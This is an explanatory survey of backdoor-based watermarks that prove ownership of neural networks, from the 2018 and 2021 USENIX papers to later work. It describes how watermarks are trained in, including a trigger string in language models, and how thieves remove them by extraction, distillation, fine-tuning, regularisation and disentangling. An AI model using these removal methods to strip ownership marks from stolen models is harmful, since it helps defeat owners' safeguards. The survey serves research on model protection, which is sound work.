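# Watermarking neural networks to prove ownership: the USENIX Security papers of 2018 and 2021 and the attacks on them

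## How can a hidden behaviour prove who trained a neural network?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the network's answers fit a set of examples, and it can take a lot of data, computing power and expertise. But the finished network is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy. Owners therefore look for ways to show that a network someone else has derives from their own.

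An owner can train a secret behaviour, called a watermark, into a model and later look for it in a suspect copy. (The word also refers to marks on the text or images that a model produces, which are a separate subject.) Two papers at the USENIX Security Symposium, a yearly computer security conference, developed this idea. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, trained a network to give chosen wrong answers on a secret set of images. In 2021, Jia and colleagues tied the secret answers to the network's ordinary task so that a copy trained on the network's outputs would also give them.

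### Two kinds of theft

The simplest theft is to copy the parameters. Adi and colleagues considered a company that sells trained networks and a buyer who passes one on in breach of the licence. An intruder who takes the file from a server is in the same position as that buyer. The copy performs exactly as well as the source model (the owner's watermarked original), and the thief can alter it. The owner may never see the stolen file. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026), which concerns watermarks in language models, assumes that the thief holds all the parameters but lets the public use the copy only through an online service.

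Model extraction does not require the model's file. The thief sends queries to the source model, records its answers and trains a new model, the extracted model, on them. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) describes attacks of this kind on the prediction services of BigML and Amazon. (An API is the interface through which other programs query a service.) Where a service returned confidence scores, an attacker could recover simple models by solving equations. A logistic regression with d weights and one constant has d + 1 unknowns, and each score gives one linear equation in them, so d + 1 well-chosen queries recover the model. Where the service returned only class labels, an attacker could still train a copy on them, with less success. Guarding the file does not prevent extraction because, as *PRADA* (2018) points out, the prediction service has to stay open to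 customers.

With large language models, the same procedure is usually called distillation, and much of it is legitimate, since companies distil their own models into smaller and cheaper ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of illicitly distilling its Claude models through over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) extended the charge to six companies in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI firms, and dated the campaigns back to at least late 2024. The 2018 watermark is meant to identify models whose parameters were copied, and it generally does not survive extraction.

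An owner can identify an untouched copy of a model by comparing its parameters with the original's, or by comparing hashes, short strings that a cryptographic function computes from a file and that change completely when a single bit of the file changes. But a thief can fine-tune the copy, which means training it a little further, perhaps on other data. Fine-tuning shifts the parameters slightly and barely changes the answers, but the hashes no longer match. A looser comparison of the parameters might still find a resemblance. However, it requires white-box access, the ability to read the suspect model's parameters, and a thief who runs an online service has no reason to grant that. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) gives this need for access as the limitation of white-box watermarks for language models. An extracted model has been trained afresh, so its parameters don't match the original's.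 Owners therefore want a test that works with black-box access, using only queries and answers.

In 2017, Uchida and colleagues proposed writing a mark into the network's parameters themselves by adding a term to the loss that training minimises. Adi and colleagues objected that anyone who learns the key can remove the mark, so the owner can prove ownership only once, and that the design did not explicitly address fraudulent claims.

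### Backdoors and trigger sets

A test by queries needs a behaviour that the source model has and that an independent model would almost never show. An independent model is one trained for the same task without any use of the source model. Correct answers are useless for this test because two good image classifiers agree about most photographs. Peculiar mistakes are much better evidence. Mapmakers who feared plagiarism used to add streets that did not exist for the same reason, since only a copied map would include them.

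A backdoor is a trained-in tendency to give a chosen wrong answer on particular inputs while behaving normally on all others. Those inputs, together with their chosen labels, make up the trigger set. Adi and colleagues define the matter as follows. Let f(x) be the correct label of an input x, let T be the set of trigger inputs, and let T_L(x) be the label that the owner has chosen for a trigger x, with T_L(x) ≠ f(x). A model M contains the backdoor if, for some small error rate ε,

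- Pr[M(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε for ordinary inputs x outside T, and
- Pr[M(x) ≠ T_L(x)] ≤ ε for inputs x in T.

Security researchers knew backdoors as a threat, since whoever trains a network for a customer can plant one unnoticed. This is the "weakness" in the 2018 paper's title. An owner can use a backdoor as a watermark to prove ownership of the network.

A set of matching answers is stronger evidence of ownership the less likely an independent model is to produce it by chance. Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026) calculate that probability in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*. If the owner draws each trigger label at random from C classes, an independent model matches any one label with probability 1/C, even if it favours some classes on unusual inputs, because the owner's labels are random. The number of matches follows a binomial distribution.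 With 50 triggers and ten classes, an independent model should match about five labels, and it will match 14 or more about 0.03% of the time. The experimental results were consistent with this. In 36,000 trials per dataset with unrelated keys, the false-alarm rate at that threshold was 0.014% on one ten-class dataset and 0.042% on the other.

A model's watermark success rate is the share of triggers to which it gives the owner's label. A stolen copy can stand out with a rate below 100%, so the watermark can still be evidence after some damage. This only works if the owner fixed the labels before seeing the suspect model. Otherwise, anyone could query a stranger's network on a hundred unusual pictures, record its answers and present them as secret labels chosen in advance.

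### How the 2018 method works

Adi and colleagues built their trigger set from 100 abstract images and assigned each one a random class. Abstract images don't belong to any of the classes in a photo collection, so the network can learn to label one "automobile" without unlearning anything about real cars. Because the images and labels are independent of one another, an owner can reveal a few of them without disclosing anything about the rest.

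Training works through the data in batches. The network classifies each batch, and the training program measures the error and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. To embed the watermark, the owner adds two trigger images with their chosen labels to every batch, and the program treats them like any other example. The experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, used batches of 100 images. One pass through the data therefore takes 500 batches and includes 1,000 trigger images, so each trigger appears about ten times as often as an ordinary photograph. Adi and colleagues also tried four and eight triggers per batch but got the best results with two. They suspect the reason is batch normalisation, a component that rescales signals inside the network using running averages over the batches, because more triggers put more weight on the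 abstract images and slow training.

An owner can include the triggers from the first step of training, or can take a finished network and continue its training with the triggers mixed in. Marking a finished network saves the expense of a new training run. Both methods gave a watermark success rate of 100% on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. In the paper's own fine-tuning tests, the marks trained from scratch held up as well as those added later, or better.

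The formal scheme has three algorithms, KeyGen, Mark and Verify. KeyGen draws the trigger images and labels and computes a commitment to each, a cryptographic record that fixes a secret at a given time without revealing it. The images, the labels and the random strings that open the commitments form the secret marking key. The commitments form the verification key, which the owner has to publish before any dispute. Mark takes a model and the marking key and returns the model with the backdoor in it. Verify takes both keys and a suspect model, and checks that the chosen labels are wrong, that the images and labels match the commitments, and that the suspect model gives the chosen label on all but a fraction ε of the triggers. For a classifier that errs on 6% of ordinary inputs, this would allow six misses in 100 triggers.

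Whoever runs Verify learns the triggers and could then retrain the model to answer them differently. Adi and colleagues consider this acceptable when a judge or another trusted party does the checking. For public proofs, they suggest embedding several trigger sets and revealing one each time, which works until the network can hold no more sets without losing accuracy. They also sketch a zero-knowledge version, in which the owner convinces a verifier that the check succeeds without disclosing the triggers still in use, but they leave an efficient implementation as an open problem.

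### What the watermark has to guarantee

Adi and colleagues set four requirements for a watermark. It must be functionality-preserving, meaning that the marked model is about as accurate as an unmarked one, because owners don't want to make their product worse in order to protect it.

Unremovability requires that a thief who holds the marked model, knows the method and has read the verification key cannot produce an equally accurate model that fails Verify. A thief with enough data and computing power can always train a new, unmarked network from scratch, so the requirement covers only thieves who use considerably fewer resources than that would take.

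The remaining two concern impostors. Unforgeability means that a person who knows only the owner's published verification key cannot pass Verify with it, and so cannot pose as the owner. Non-trivial ownership means that nobody can prepare a pair of keys in advance and then use it to claim any model that appears later. Random labels prevent this, by the arithmetic above, because the impostor would have to guess nearly all the answers of a network they had not yet seen.

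The paper proves that any "strong" backdoor, combined with a commitment scheme, yields a watermark with all of these properties. A backdoor counts as strong only if it is hard to remove for anyone who does not know the triggers, so the theorem largely assumes that the watermark resists removal. Its guarantee against forgery is better supported, because commitments are standard cryptography. Only experiments can show whether 100 abstract images in a real network amount to a strong backdoor.

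### The cost in accuracy

Adi and colleagues used ResNet-18, an image-classification network with 18 layers, in their experiments. Their datasets were the two CIFAR collections and ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Dataset | Test accuracy, unmarked | Test accuracy, marked from scratch | Test accuracy, marked after training | Watermark success rate, unmarked | Watermark success rate, marked |
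|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.42% | 93.81% | 93.65% | 7% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.01% | 73.67% | 73.62% | 1% | 100% |
| ImageNet | 66.64% | 66.51% | – | 0% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, the network marked from scratch was 0.39 percentage points more accurate than the unmarked one. The largest loss in any setting, on CIFAR-100, was also 0.39 points. Adi and colleagues give a single figure for each setting, without the spread between training runs, so differences of this size may well be noise. The figures do support the claim that marking causes little loss of accuracy. On the triggers, the unmarked networks scored close to chance, which is 10% with ten classes, 1% with 100 and 0.1% with 1,000. The ImageNet accuracies are slightly below those in the literature because Adi and colleagues cut training short to save computing time.

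A network can store the mark with little loss of accuracy because modern networks have far more parameters than their task requires. ResNet-18 has roughly 11 million, while the secret, 100 random choices among ten classes, takes only 100 × log₂ 10, or about 332 bits. Large networks can memorise random labels for whole training sets, let alone for 100 images. Abstract patterns also help because they look nothing like photographs, so the network can give them arbitrary labels without shifting the boundary between, say, cats and dogs.

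Hyperdimensional classifiers show that spare capacity does not explain everything. They turn each input into a long vector (10,000 numbers in the experiments of Poursiami and colleagues) and store one prototype vector per class. In the simplest version, the prototype is the sum of all training vectors in the class, so a few triggers have little effect on it. When there were 1% as many triggers as ordinary examples, the classifier matched on average only 3.0 to 7.7 of 50 trigger labels, no better than chance. On a dataset of smartphone motion readings, the watermark worked only once the proportion reached 25%, and accuracy fell substantially. On a dataset of clothing images, even 50% did not meet the stricter of two thresholds. *HDMark* (2026) reports that a trigger set lowers this type of classifier's accuracy by up to 8.3 percentage points.

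Yet two other versions, with vectors of the same length, matched 47.7 to 50.0 triggers on average and lost at most 0.58 points. Unlike the others, they change their prototypes only after a mistake, so they keep adjusting to a trigger until they classify it correctly, then stop. Ordinary neural networks, which are also trained by reducing errors, lost at most 0.34 points in the same experiments. Watermarking a model with almost no loss of accuracy thus seems to need both room for the secret and a training procedure that corrects errors on individual examples.

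### Backdoor watermarks in 2026

Researchers still build on the method, mostly for models that do more than classify images. In *R-CoT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two open language models to add unnecessary checking steps to their reasoning whenever a mathematics question contains the string "thgirypoc", which is "copyright" backwards. The trigger worked in 99.8% to 100% of cases, and accuracy on ordinary questions was within 2.94 points of the unmarked models' accuracy. The check also requires a special system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's question. The reported false-positive rate of zero covers only questions without the trigger word, so it does not show how an independent model would react to the same prompt and trigger.

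A deliberately wrong answer could do damage in robot control. In *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore designed a mark that stays inactive in normal operation, for models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. To check for the mark, the verifier swaps two of the suspect model's internal modules for specially trained ones, which return a probability that the mark is present. That probability averaged at least 99.7% for marked models and at most 0.6% for unmarked ones on a standard set of manipulation tasks. But the suspect's operator has to open the interfaces to those modules, and a thief offering the model as an online service would not have to give ordinary customers that access.

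## How do entangled watermarks survive in a copy trained on a model's answers?

A thief who copies a model by extraction chooses the queries and has no reason to include the owner's triggers. The copy can therefore learn the watermark only from the model's answers to other inputs.

### Why extraction loses an ordinary backdoor

*Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2021) explains why a copy can lose a watermark, using a network small enough to work through by hand. The network takes two numbers, x1 and x2, and answers 0 or 1. The owner has also trained it to answer 1 when x2 = −1, a value outside the range of ordinary inputs. Its units are ReLUs, which pass on a positive signal unchanged and output zero for a negative one. A unit that responds only to negative values of x2 can store the watermark, and that unit outputs zero on ordinary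 inputs.

The thief's queries reveal nothing about the watermark, so the copy learns roughly sigmoid(0.96·x1 + 1.08·x2 − 1). The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the copy answers 1 when the sum in brackets is positive. When x2 = −1, the copy's ReLU units turn the negative value into 0, which leaves about 0.96·x1 − 1. This is negative for any x1 below 1.04, so the copy answers 0 and lacks the watermark, even though the thief did nothing to remove it.

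Image classifiers show the same separation. In *DeepTracer*, Yang, Chen and colleagues put the abstract-image watermark of 2018 into a classifier and found that photographs and triggers activated different groups of neurons. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T2S*, also attribute the loss of watermarks in extraction to this separation. Poursiami and colleagues ran experiments in which the thief's queries were task data that the owner had not used for training. The copies' matches with the triggers fell to chance for every type of model, including conventional neural networks.

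A copy sometimes keeps part of the watermark, depending on the queries used to train it. Yang and colleagues extracted CIFAR-10 models that carried the abstract-image watermark. When the thief started from a few real task images and generated variations on them, the copies gave the owner's label about 10% of the time, as an unmarked model did. Copies made with Knockoff, an extraction method that uses unrelated public photographs as queries, gave the owner's label 25% of the time when the source model returned only labels and 44% when it returned confidence scores. These photographs presumably activate some of the neurons that hold the watermark.

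Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Class-feature Watermark*, derive a condition under which extraction cannot copy a behaviour. In a linear model, the copy's answer to any input is a weighted sum of the answers the thief collected. If all these answers, treated as vectors, are at right angles to the watermark's answers, no weighting can reproduce the watermark. For deeper networks, they compare the average internal signals for triggers and for ordinary data at each layer and take the lowest cosine similarity, which is 0 for unrelated signals and 1 for signals pointing the same way. When this measure was below 0.3, the success rate of backdoors in extracted models dropped sharply. Even a backdoor triggered by a plain sticker on a photograph carried over to the copy when the similarity was high enough. So the trigger's appearance seems to matter less than whether the network processes it with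 the features it uses for its task.

### Tying the watermark to the task

Jia and colleagues call their method Entangled Watermark Embedding. A watermark is entangled when the model uses the same internal features for watermarked inputs as for ordinary data. The owner chooses a source class and a target class, adds a small pattern to examples of the source class, and labels the results as the target class. For example, the owner could put a small square on pictures of trousers and label them as coats. An algorithm places the pattern where changing the picture would most increase entanglement.

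This requires a measure of entanglement. Jia and colleagues use the soft nearest neighbour loss, in the form given by Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*. For a batch of b examples with internal representations x₁ … x_b and group labels y₁ … y_b, it is

SNNL = −(1/b) Σᵢ log [ Σ_{j≠i, yⱼ=yᵢ} exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/T) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/T) ]

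The fraction in the square brackets is the probability that a neighbour of example i belongs to i's own group, when the neighbour is picked at random and closer examples are more likely to be picked. In the watermarking method, the two groups are the triggers and ordinary examples of the target class. A high loss means strong entanglement. If the network keeps the groups well apart, the fraction is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0. If the groups are equally large and thoroughly mixed, the fraction is about one half and the loss is about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.

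The temperature T controls how much distant examples affect the measure. When T is low, only the closest neighbours count. Frosst and colleagues use gradient descent to adjust T to the value that gives the lowest loss, and Jia and colleagues also update it during training.

The full training loss is

L = L_CE − κ · Σ_l SNNL_l

L_CE is cross-entropy, the usual measure of classification error, and the sum runs over the network's layers. Because of the minus sign, training to minimise L increases entanglement, and the constant κ sets how strongly. The owner trains on several ordinary batches for the task alone, with κ at zero, then on a batch that mixes triggers with real examples of the target class and includes the entanglement term, and repeats the cycle. As a result, the features that recognise a real coat also respond to the marked trousers. A thief who wants a copy that recognises coats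 will query the source model with coats, and the copy then learns much of what it needs to respond to the trigger. Training takes 1.5 to 2 times as long as usual.

Entanglement does not have to reduce accuracy. When Frosst and colleagues entangled the ordinary classes of CIFAR-10 with one another, accuracy averaged 89.90% over 100 runs, against 89.71% without entanglement. Entangling a watermark is harder, because the triggers are altered pictures of the source class, and drawing them towards the target class can blur the boundary between the two classes.

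### How much of the watermark reaches the copy

In the main extraction test, the attacker queried the source model with that model's own training data. The test compared the entangled watermark with a baseline that used a patch as its trigger and had no entanglement term. The datasets included MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and Speech Commands (recordings of single words). Jia and colleagues usually report the watermark's success rate after subtracting the rate at which an unwatermarked model gives the target label, so a success rate near zero means no detectable watermark.

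| Dataset | Success in extracted model, baseline | Success in extracted model, entangled | Accuracy cost of entanglement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.31% | 65.68% | 0.12 |
| Fashion MNIST | 8.96% | 58.10% | 0.17 |
| Fashion MNIST, ResNet | 5.68% | 24.63% | 3.31 |
| Speech Commands | 3.55% | 41.65% | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.83% | 18.74% | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.31% | 21.55% | 0.26 |
| Average | 5.77% | 38.39% | 0.81 |

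Entanglement raised the success rate on every dataset, but much less on the harder ones. On CIFAR-10 the rate was 18.74 ± 12.3% with entanglement and 7.83 ± 14.23% without, and these ranges overlap so much that they are weak evidence of an improvement. Fashion MNIST appears twice because Jia and colleagues also tested it with a ResNet, a deeper network. With the ResNet, the success rate fell by more than half and the accuracy loss rose to 3.3 points. A larger network has more room to store a trigger separately from its task, which may explain why the two are harder to entangle.

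The baseline uses a patch rather than the abstract images of 2018, so the table shows what the entanglement term adds to a patch backdoor. Most of the evidence that the 2018 watermark itself disappears during extraction comes from the later experiments described above.

The result also depends on the thief's queries. Using training data as queries favours the watermark, because entanglement works through queries that resemble the task, although such data is also the best material for making an accurate copy. Yang and colleagues re-tested the method with other queries. When the thief generated variations on a few real images, the copies' success rate was 57% to 64% on Fashion MNIST and 71% to 80% on CIFAR-10. With Knockoff's unrelated photographs, it was zero on Fashion MNIST and 5% to 13% on CIFAR-10. The Knockoff copies of the Fashion MNIST model were less than 50% accurate, so the thief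 had gained little, but those of the CIFAR-10 model classified 59% to 66% of ordinary images correctly. The abstract images of 2018 did better than the entangled watermark in these Knockoff tests.

The same re-test found larger accuracy losses, of 5.17 points on Fashion MNIST and 4.14 on CIFAR-10. In the CIFAR-10 source model, the entangled watermark worked on only 19.44% of triggers. It is hard to see how copies could inherit a success rate of 80% from such a model. The copies classified only about half of ordinary images correctly, and they may simply have predicted the target class too often.

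Xiao and colleagues got a much better result on the same dataset, using ResNet-18 and making triggers 5% of the training data. The watermark worked on 99.88% of triggers in the source model and on more than 99% in copies from two extraction methods, each with 25,000 queries. It lowered accuracy by about 1.6 points. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, it worked on about 60% of triggers in the copies. The queries for both methods came from a pool that contained some real task images as well as unrelated ones, which probably helped. The three sets of CIFAR-10 results differ in network, settings and queries, so an owner can't reliably use them to predict how a new model's watermark will survive, and would have to extract copies of that model and test them.

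In later work, Mei and colleagues simulate the theft during training. They first train two models, a source model with an ordinary watermark and an unmarked model that stands in for the thief's copy. They then alternate between training the simulated copy on the source model's answers to ordinary data and adjusting the source model's parameters to reduce the copy's error on the triggers. In a CIFAR-10 test with an actual Knockoff attack, one pass of this training sharply raised the watermark's success in the stolen copy, while accuracy dipped slightly before recovering. Yang and colleagues instead change the triggers, assembling each from four shrunken photographs of real task classes. Their watermark worked on 75% to 99% of triggers in Knockoff copies of a CIFAR-10 model.

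### How many queries an ownership claim needs

According to Jia and colleagues, an owner can claim a stolen copy with 95% confidence after fewer than 100 queries. The test asks whether the suspect model gives the target label more often than chance would explain. With ten classes, they take chance to be 10%. If the suspect gives the target label on a share p of n triggers, the result passes a one-sided test at the 95% level when

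(p − 0.1) / √(p(1 − p)/n) ≥ 1.645

For the MNIST copies, at 65.68%, a handful of queries is enough. For CIFAR-10, the formula with p = 0.1874 gives n ≈ 54. With 54 queries, the expected result only just reaches the threshold, and because the actual count varies by chance, the test passes about half the time. With 100 queries it passes roughly 70% of the time, and an owner who wants to succeed in 95% of cases needs about 215. The figure of under 100 is therefore right for a typical result, but that many queries won't always be enough. If 18.74% is already net of an unwatermarked model's rate, the raw rate is higher and the owner needs fewer queries.

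More queries cannot make the watermark detectable in every copy. The success rate on CIFAR-10 varied by 12.3 percentage points, and a copy that far below the average would give the target label 6.4% of the time. If that is the raw rate, it is below the 10% expected by chance.

A threshold of 95% is also lenient for an accusation of theft, since one independent model in twenty would be wrongly identified as a copy. Poursiami and colleagues calculate that, with ten classes, a 1% false-alarm rate requires 11 matches out of 50. An average CIFAR-10 copy would produce about nine.

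The assumption that an independent model matches the trigger labels 10% of the time is a bigger problem. The random labels of the 2018 scheme guarantee that rate, but the entangled scheme gives all triggers the same target label, which an independent model may predict more or less often than chance. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues measured a rate of 0.91% in an unwatermarked model, while Xiao and colleagues measured 17.53%. A 100-query test against 10% would wrongly identify an independent model with the higher rate as a copy about six times in ten. The owner therefore needs to measure the rate in several independent models first and test the suspect model against that.

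### Jia and colleagues' own removal tests

A thief who has extracted a model holds all its parameters and can then try to remove any watermark it inherited. Jia and colleagues tested several such attacks, including pruning, which deletes neurons that are rarely active on ordinary data, and fine-pruning, which adds further training to repair the damage. An ordinary backdoor tends to rely on these rarely active neurons. Entanglement makes both attacks less effective because the neurons that respond to the trigger also process ordinary data, so deleting them reduces accuracy.

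Neural Cleanse, a method for detecting backdoors, searches for the smallest pattern that would make a model assign inputs from all other classes to a given class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, that class probably has a backdoor. The method did not detect the entangled watermark, whose trigger is meant to work on only one source class. Xiao and colleagues later got the same result with a watermarked CIFAR-10 model.

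A thief can also leave the watermark in place and try to block the owner's test by using an anomaly detector to refuse queries that produce unusual activations in the network. But entangled triggers produce activations similar to those of real target-class examples, so a detector strict enough to catch them also refuses ordinary customers' queries.

In the most effective attack, a thief who knows the method reverses the sign of the entanglement term, so that training pulls the two groups apart. To do this well, the thief has to guess the source and target classes. On Fashion MNIST, disentangling the wrong pair cut the watermark success rate from 48.81% to 22.82%, and disentangling the right pair cut it to 6.34%. By the formula above, the owner could still expect to reach the threshold with about 30 queries at 22.82%, but the claim fails at 6.34% because that is below the assumed chance rate.

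The watermark therefore depends on keeping its settings secret. Jia and colleagues reply that with K classes a thief faces K(K − 1) possible pairs, which is 90 for ten classes and 9,900 for a hundred. Ninety is tiny by the standards of cryptography, where a key typically has at least 2¹²⁸ possible values. The thief's main difficulty is being unable to check a guess without the trigger. But even a wrong guess cut the watermark's success rate by more than half, and a thief could try several pairs, though this would take more training and probably reduce accuracy.

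## Do the watermarks survive deliberate removal?

A thief who suspects a watermark can try to destroy it without knowing the triggers. Adi and colleagues argued that such attempts would fail. They supported this with several experiments and a proof, though the proof assumes a strong backdoor.

### The assumption in the 2018 proof

A backdoor is strong if any method an attacker could use to remove it within time t, while keeping the model equally accurate, would also produce an accurate model within time t from any other starting network, even a useless one. Removing the watermark then takes as much work as training a new network.

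The thief can also read the owner's published verification key, which contains commitments to the triggers. Most of the proof deals with whether this key could help the thief remove the watermark. If the commitments were replaced, one at a time, with commitments to unrelated images, the thief's chance of success would not change noticeably, because a commitment reveals nothing about its contents. After the last replacement, the key would have no connection with the watermark, so a thief who succeeds with the key would also succeed without it. By the definition of a strong backdoor, that thief could also train an accurate network from any starting point in the same short time. This contradicts the assumption that training takes much longer. The reasoning is sound, but it shows only that publishing the commitments does not make removal easier.

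The definition of a strong backdoor limits only the attacker's computing time and lets the attacker look up the correct label of any input. Real thieves may steal a model to avoid collecting and labelling data. An extraction that takes as long as the original training therefore does not contradict the theorem, even if it saves the thief all the labelling.

### Fine-tuning and new tasks

In the fine-tuning experiments, the thief had as many training examples as the owner and made as many passes through them. The thief retrained either every layer or only the output layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores. Each option was tested with the existing output layer and with a randomised one, making four tests. Networks watermarked from the start of training kept roughly the same accuracy on the triggers in all four. On CIFAR-100, networks watermarked after training lost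 most of the watermark when the thief randomised the output layer and retrained every layer.

A thief may also want the network for a different task. Adi and colleagues retrained marked networks on new datasets, including the photograph collection STL-10, and then tested whether the triggers still worked.

| Original task | New task | Trigger accuracy | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 72% | 10% |
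| CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | 62% | 1% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 24% | 0.1% |

All three networks would fail the formal Verify algorithm, which tolerates only a few misses. But even the lowest figure is 240 times the chance rate, which is strong statistical evidence.

But the owner could not have obtained these figures by querying the thief's service. A network retrained for a new task has a new output layer with new classes, so it can no longer output most of the owner's labels. Adi and colleagues had saved the original output layer and put it back before testing, so their results show that much of the watermark remains in the network's internal features. An owner would need access to the network's weights to run the same test, perhaps through a court-ordered inspection.

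### Two attacks from 2019

Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, tested stronger attacks on the abstract-image watermark and on watermarks that add a logo or a fixed noise pattern to ordinary images. They reasoned that a network memorises triggers as exceptions, so a thief who reproduces or preserves only the main task should lose the watermark.

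The black-box attack is a model extraction. The thief needs unlabelled images from the same field and the source model's predicted class for each, but not its confidence scores. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Shafieinejad and colleagues split the training data so that the owner and the thief shared no images. Doing the same for CIFAR-100 would have lowered accuracy by ten points, so they let the two sets overlap.

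The white-box attack starts from the stolen parameters. It first trains the network with a strong penalty on large weights (regularisation), which erases memorised exceptions but also lowers accuracy. It then restores the accuracy by fine-tuning the network on images that the stolen model has labelled. Neither attack requires correct labels or any trigger. The results for the abstract images were as follows.

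| Dataset | Accuracy lost, black-box | Trigger labels matched, black-box | Training the marked model | Black-box attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2% | 8.6% | 2.6 min | 5 min | 2.1 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 3% | 20% | 112 min | 158 min | 33 min |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.2% | 1% | 203 min | 177 min | 10 min |

On MNIST and CIFAR-100, the copies matched no more trigger-set labels than expected by chance. On CIFAR-10 they matched 20%, compared with the 10% expected by chance. If the trigger set contained 100 images, as in the original scheme, an independent model would match at least 20% only about 0.2% of the time, so the owner would still have had some evidence.

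The black-box attack took longer than the original training on two of the three datasets, so it barely challenges a theorem about attackers with limited time. The white-box attack challenges the theorem more directly. It matched the black-box attack's accuracy in less than a third of the original training time on CIFAR-10 and about a twentieth on CIFAR-100, and a watermark that a thief can remove that quickly is not a strong backdoor.

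The white-box experiments gave the thief one unrealistic advantage. Shafieinejad and colleagues stopped the first phase when the model's accuracy on the triggers had fallen far enough, which a real thief could not measure. As a partial substitute, they trained a detector on the internal activations of ten marked and ten unmarked models. It recognised the abstract-image watermark in other models with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. A thief could not rely on it to decide exactly when to stop, but a cautious thief could regularise for longer and spend more time repairing the model.

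The 2018 fine-tuning tests were probably too gentle. They used the last learning rate from the original training, which was a hundredth of the initial one, so each step changed the parameters very little. Shafieinejad and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues attributed the watermark's apparent resilience to this low rate, and removed the watermark by fine-tuning with a mixture of labelled and unlabelled data.

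### Eleven schemes under the same attacks

Researchers who proposed watermarks each chose which attacks to test, so their claims were hard to compare. In *SoK*, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) therefore ran the same tests on eleven schemes, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Three members of the team had also worked on the 2019 attacks.

Seven of the schemes, including the 2018 watermark and the entangled watermark of Jia and colleagues, train a secret response into the model. Three others, including the 2017 method of Uchida and colleagues, write a message into the parameters or internal activations. The eleventh, DAWN, leaves the model unchanged and gives false answers to a small share of customers' queries, so that a copy trained on its answers learns the false ones.

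The attacks belong to three families:

- Input preprocessing changes each query before it reaches the stolen model, for example by blurring or compressing the image, in the hope of spoiling the trigger.
- Model modification changes the stolen parameters, for example by fine-tuning, pruning or regularisation.
- Model extraction, in most versions, needs only black-box access to the source model.

Thieves who modified the model had a third of the training data, while those who extracted it had all the training images without their labels. Both sides could choose the best of several settings for their method.

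An attack succeeded if it reduced accuracy by at most five percentage points and pushed the watermark below a decision threshold. To set the thresholds, Lukas and colleagues generated 100 watermarking keys per scheme and tested them on 30 unmarked models for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet. They set each threshold at the level an unmarked model would exceed 5% of the time. For the 2018 watermark on CIFAR-10, this was about 15% of the triggers, so the copies from 2019, which matched 20%, would still have counted as marked. A stricter limit on false alarms would have made it harder for a watermark to survive.

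No scheme withstood every attack. The main results for the two USENIX watermarks were:

| Attack | 2018 watermark, CIFAR-10 | 2018 watermark, ImageNet | Entangled, CIFAR-10 | Entangled, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularisation, then fine-tuning | removed | removed | removed | survived |
| Weight shifting | removed | survived | survived | survived |
| Neural Cleanse | survived | survived | survived | survived |
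| Knockoff | survived | survived | survived | survived |
| Retraining on the model's answers | removed | removed | survived | survived |
| Retraining with another architecture | removed | removed | removed | survived |
| Transfer learning | removed | removed | removed | removed |

Weight shifting moves the parameters of each layer away from their average, then fine-tunes the model to repair the damage. Lukas and colleagues designed it to remove marks in the parameters, but it also removed the 2018 watermark on CIFAR-10. Some forms of blurring the images also removed that watermark, as did passing them through a network that compresses and reconstructs them. A watermark can also count as surviving because the attack left the model too inaccurate for the attack to count as successful. For instance, the Knockoff copies of the ImageNet models never became accurate.

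The comparison supports the main claim for entanglement. Ordinary retraining removed the 2018 watermark on both datasets but did not remove the entangled watermark on either. The entangled watermark was also among the slowest to remove, and removing it on ImageNet lowered accuracy by three points, more than for any other scheme.

Transfer learning nevertheless removed the entangled watermark on both datasets. In this attack, the thief starts from a public model trained on unrelated photographs and fine-tunes it on the source model's answers. (In the 2018 transfer tests, by contrast, the thief retrained the owner's network for a new task.) The copy can already detect edges, textures and other simple patterns, so it does not have to learn them from the source model. Lukas and colleagues suspect that the watermark is in these simple features, which would explain why it carries over in retraining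 but not in transfer learning, though they did not test this directly.

Because of memory limits, Lukas and colleagues applied the entanglement term to one layer instead of all of them, which may have weakened the entangled watermark. But the thief's queries came from the owner's training data, which usually helps such a watermark reach the copy.

Transfer learning is also cheap. On ImageNet it took 23 hours on one graphics processor, which costs about $10 at rental prices, while training from scratch took 100 hours and cost $43. Getting enough suitable images is a greater obstacle. On CIFAR-10 the attack needed about 5,000 unlabelled images, compared with 20,000 for retraining, but on ImageNet it needed at least 500,000 to succeed.

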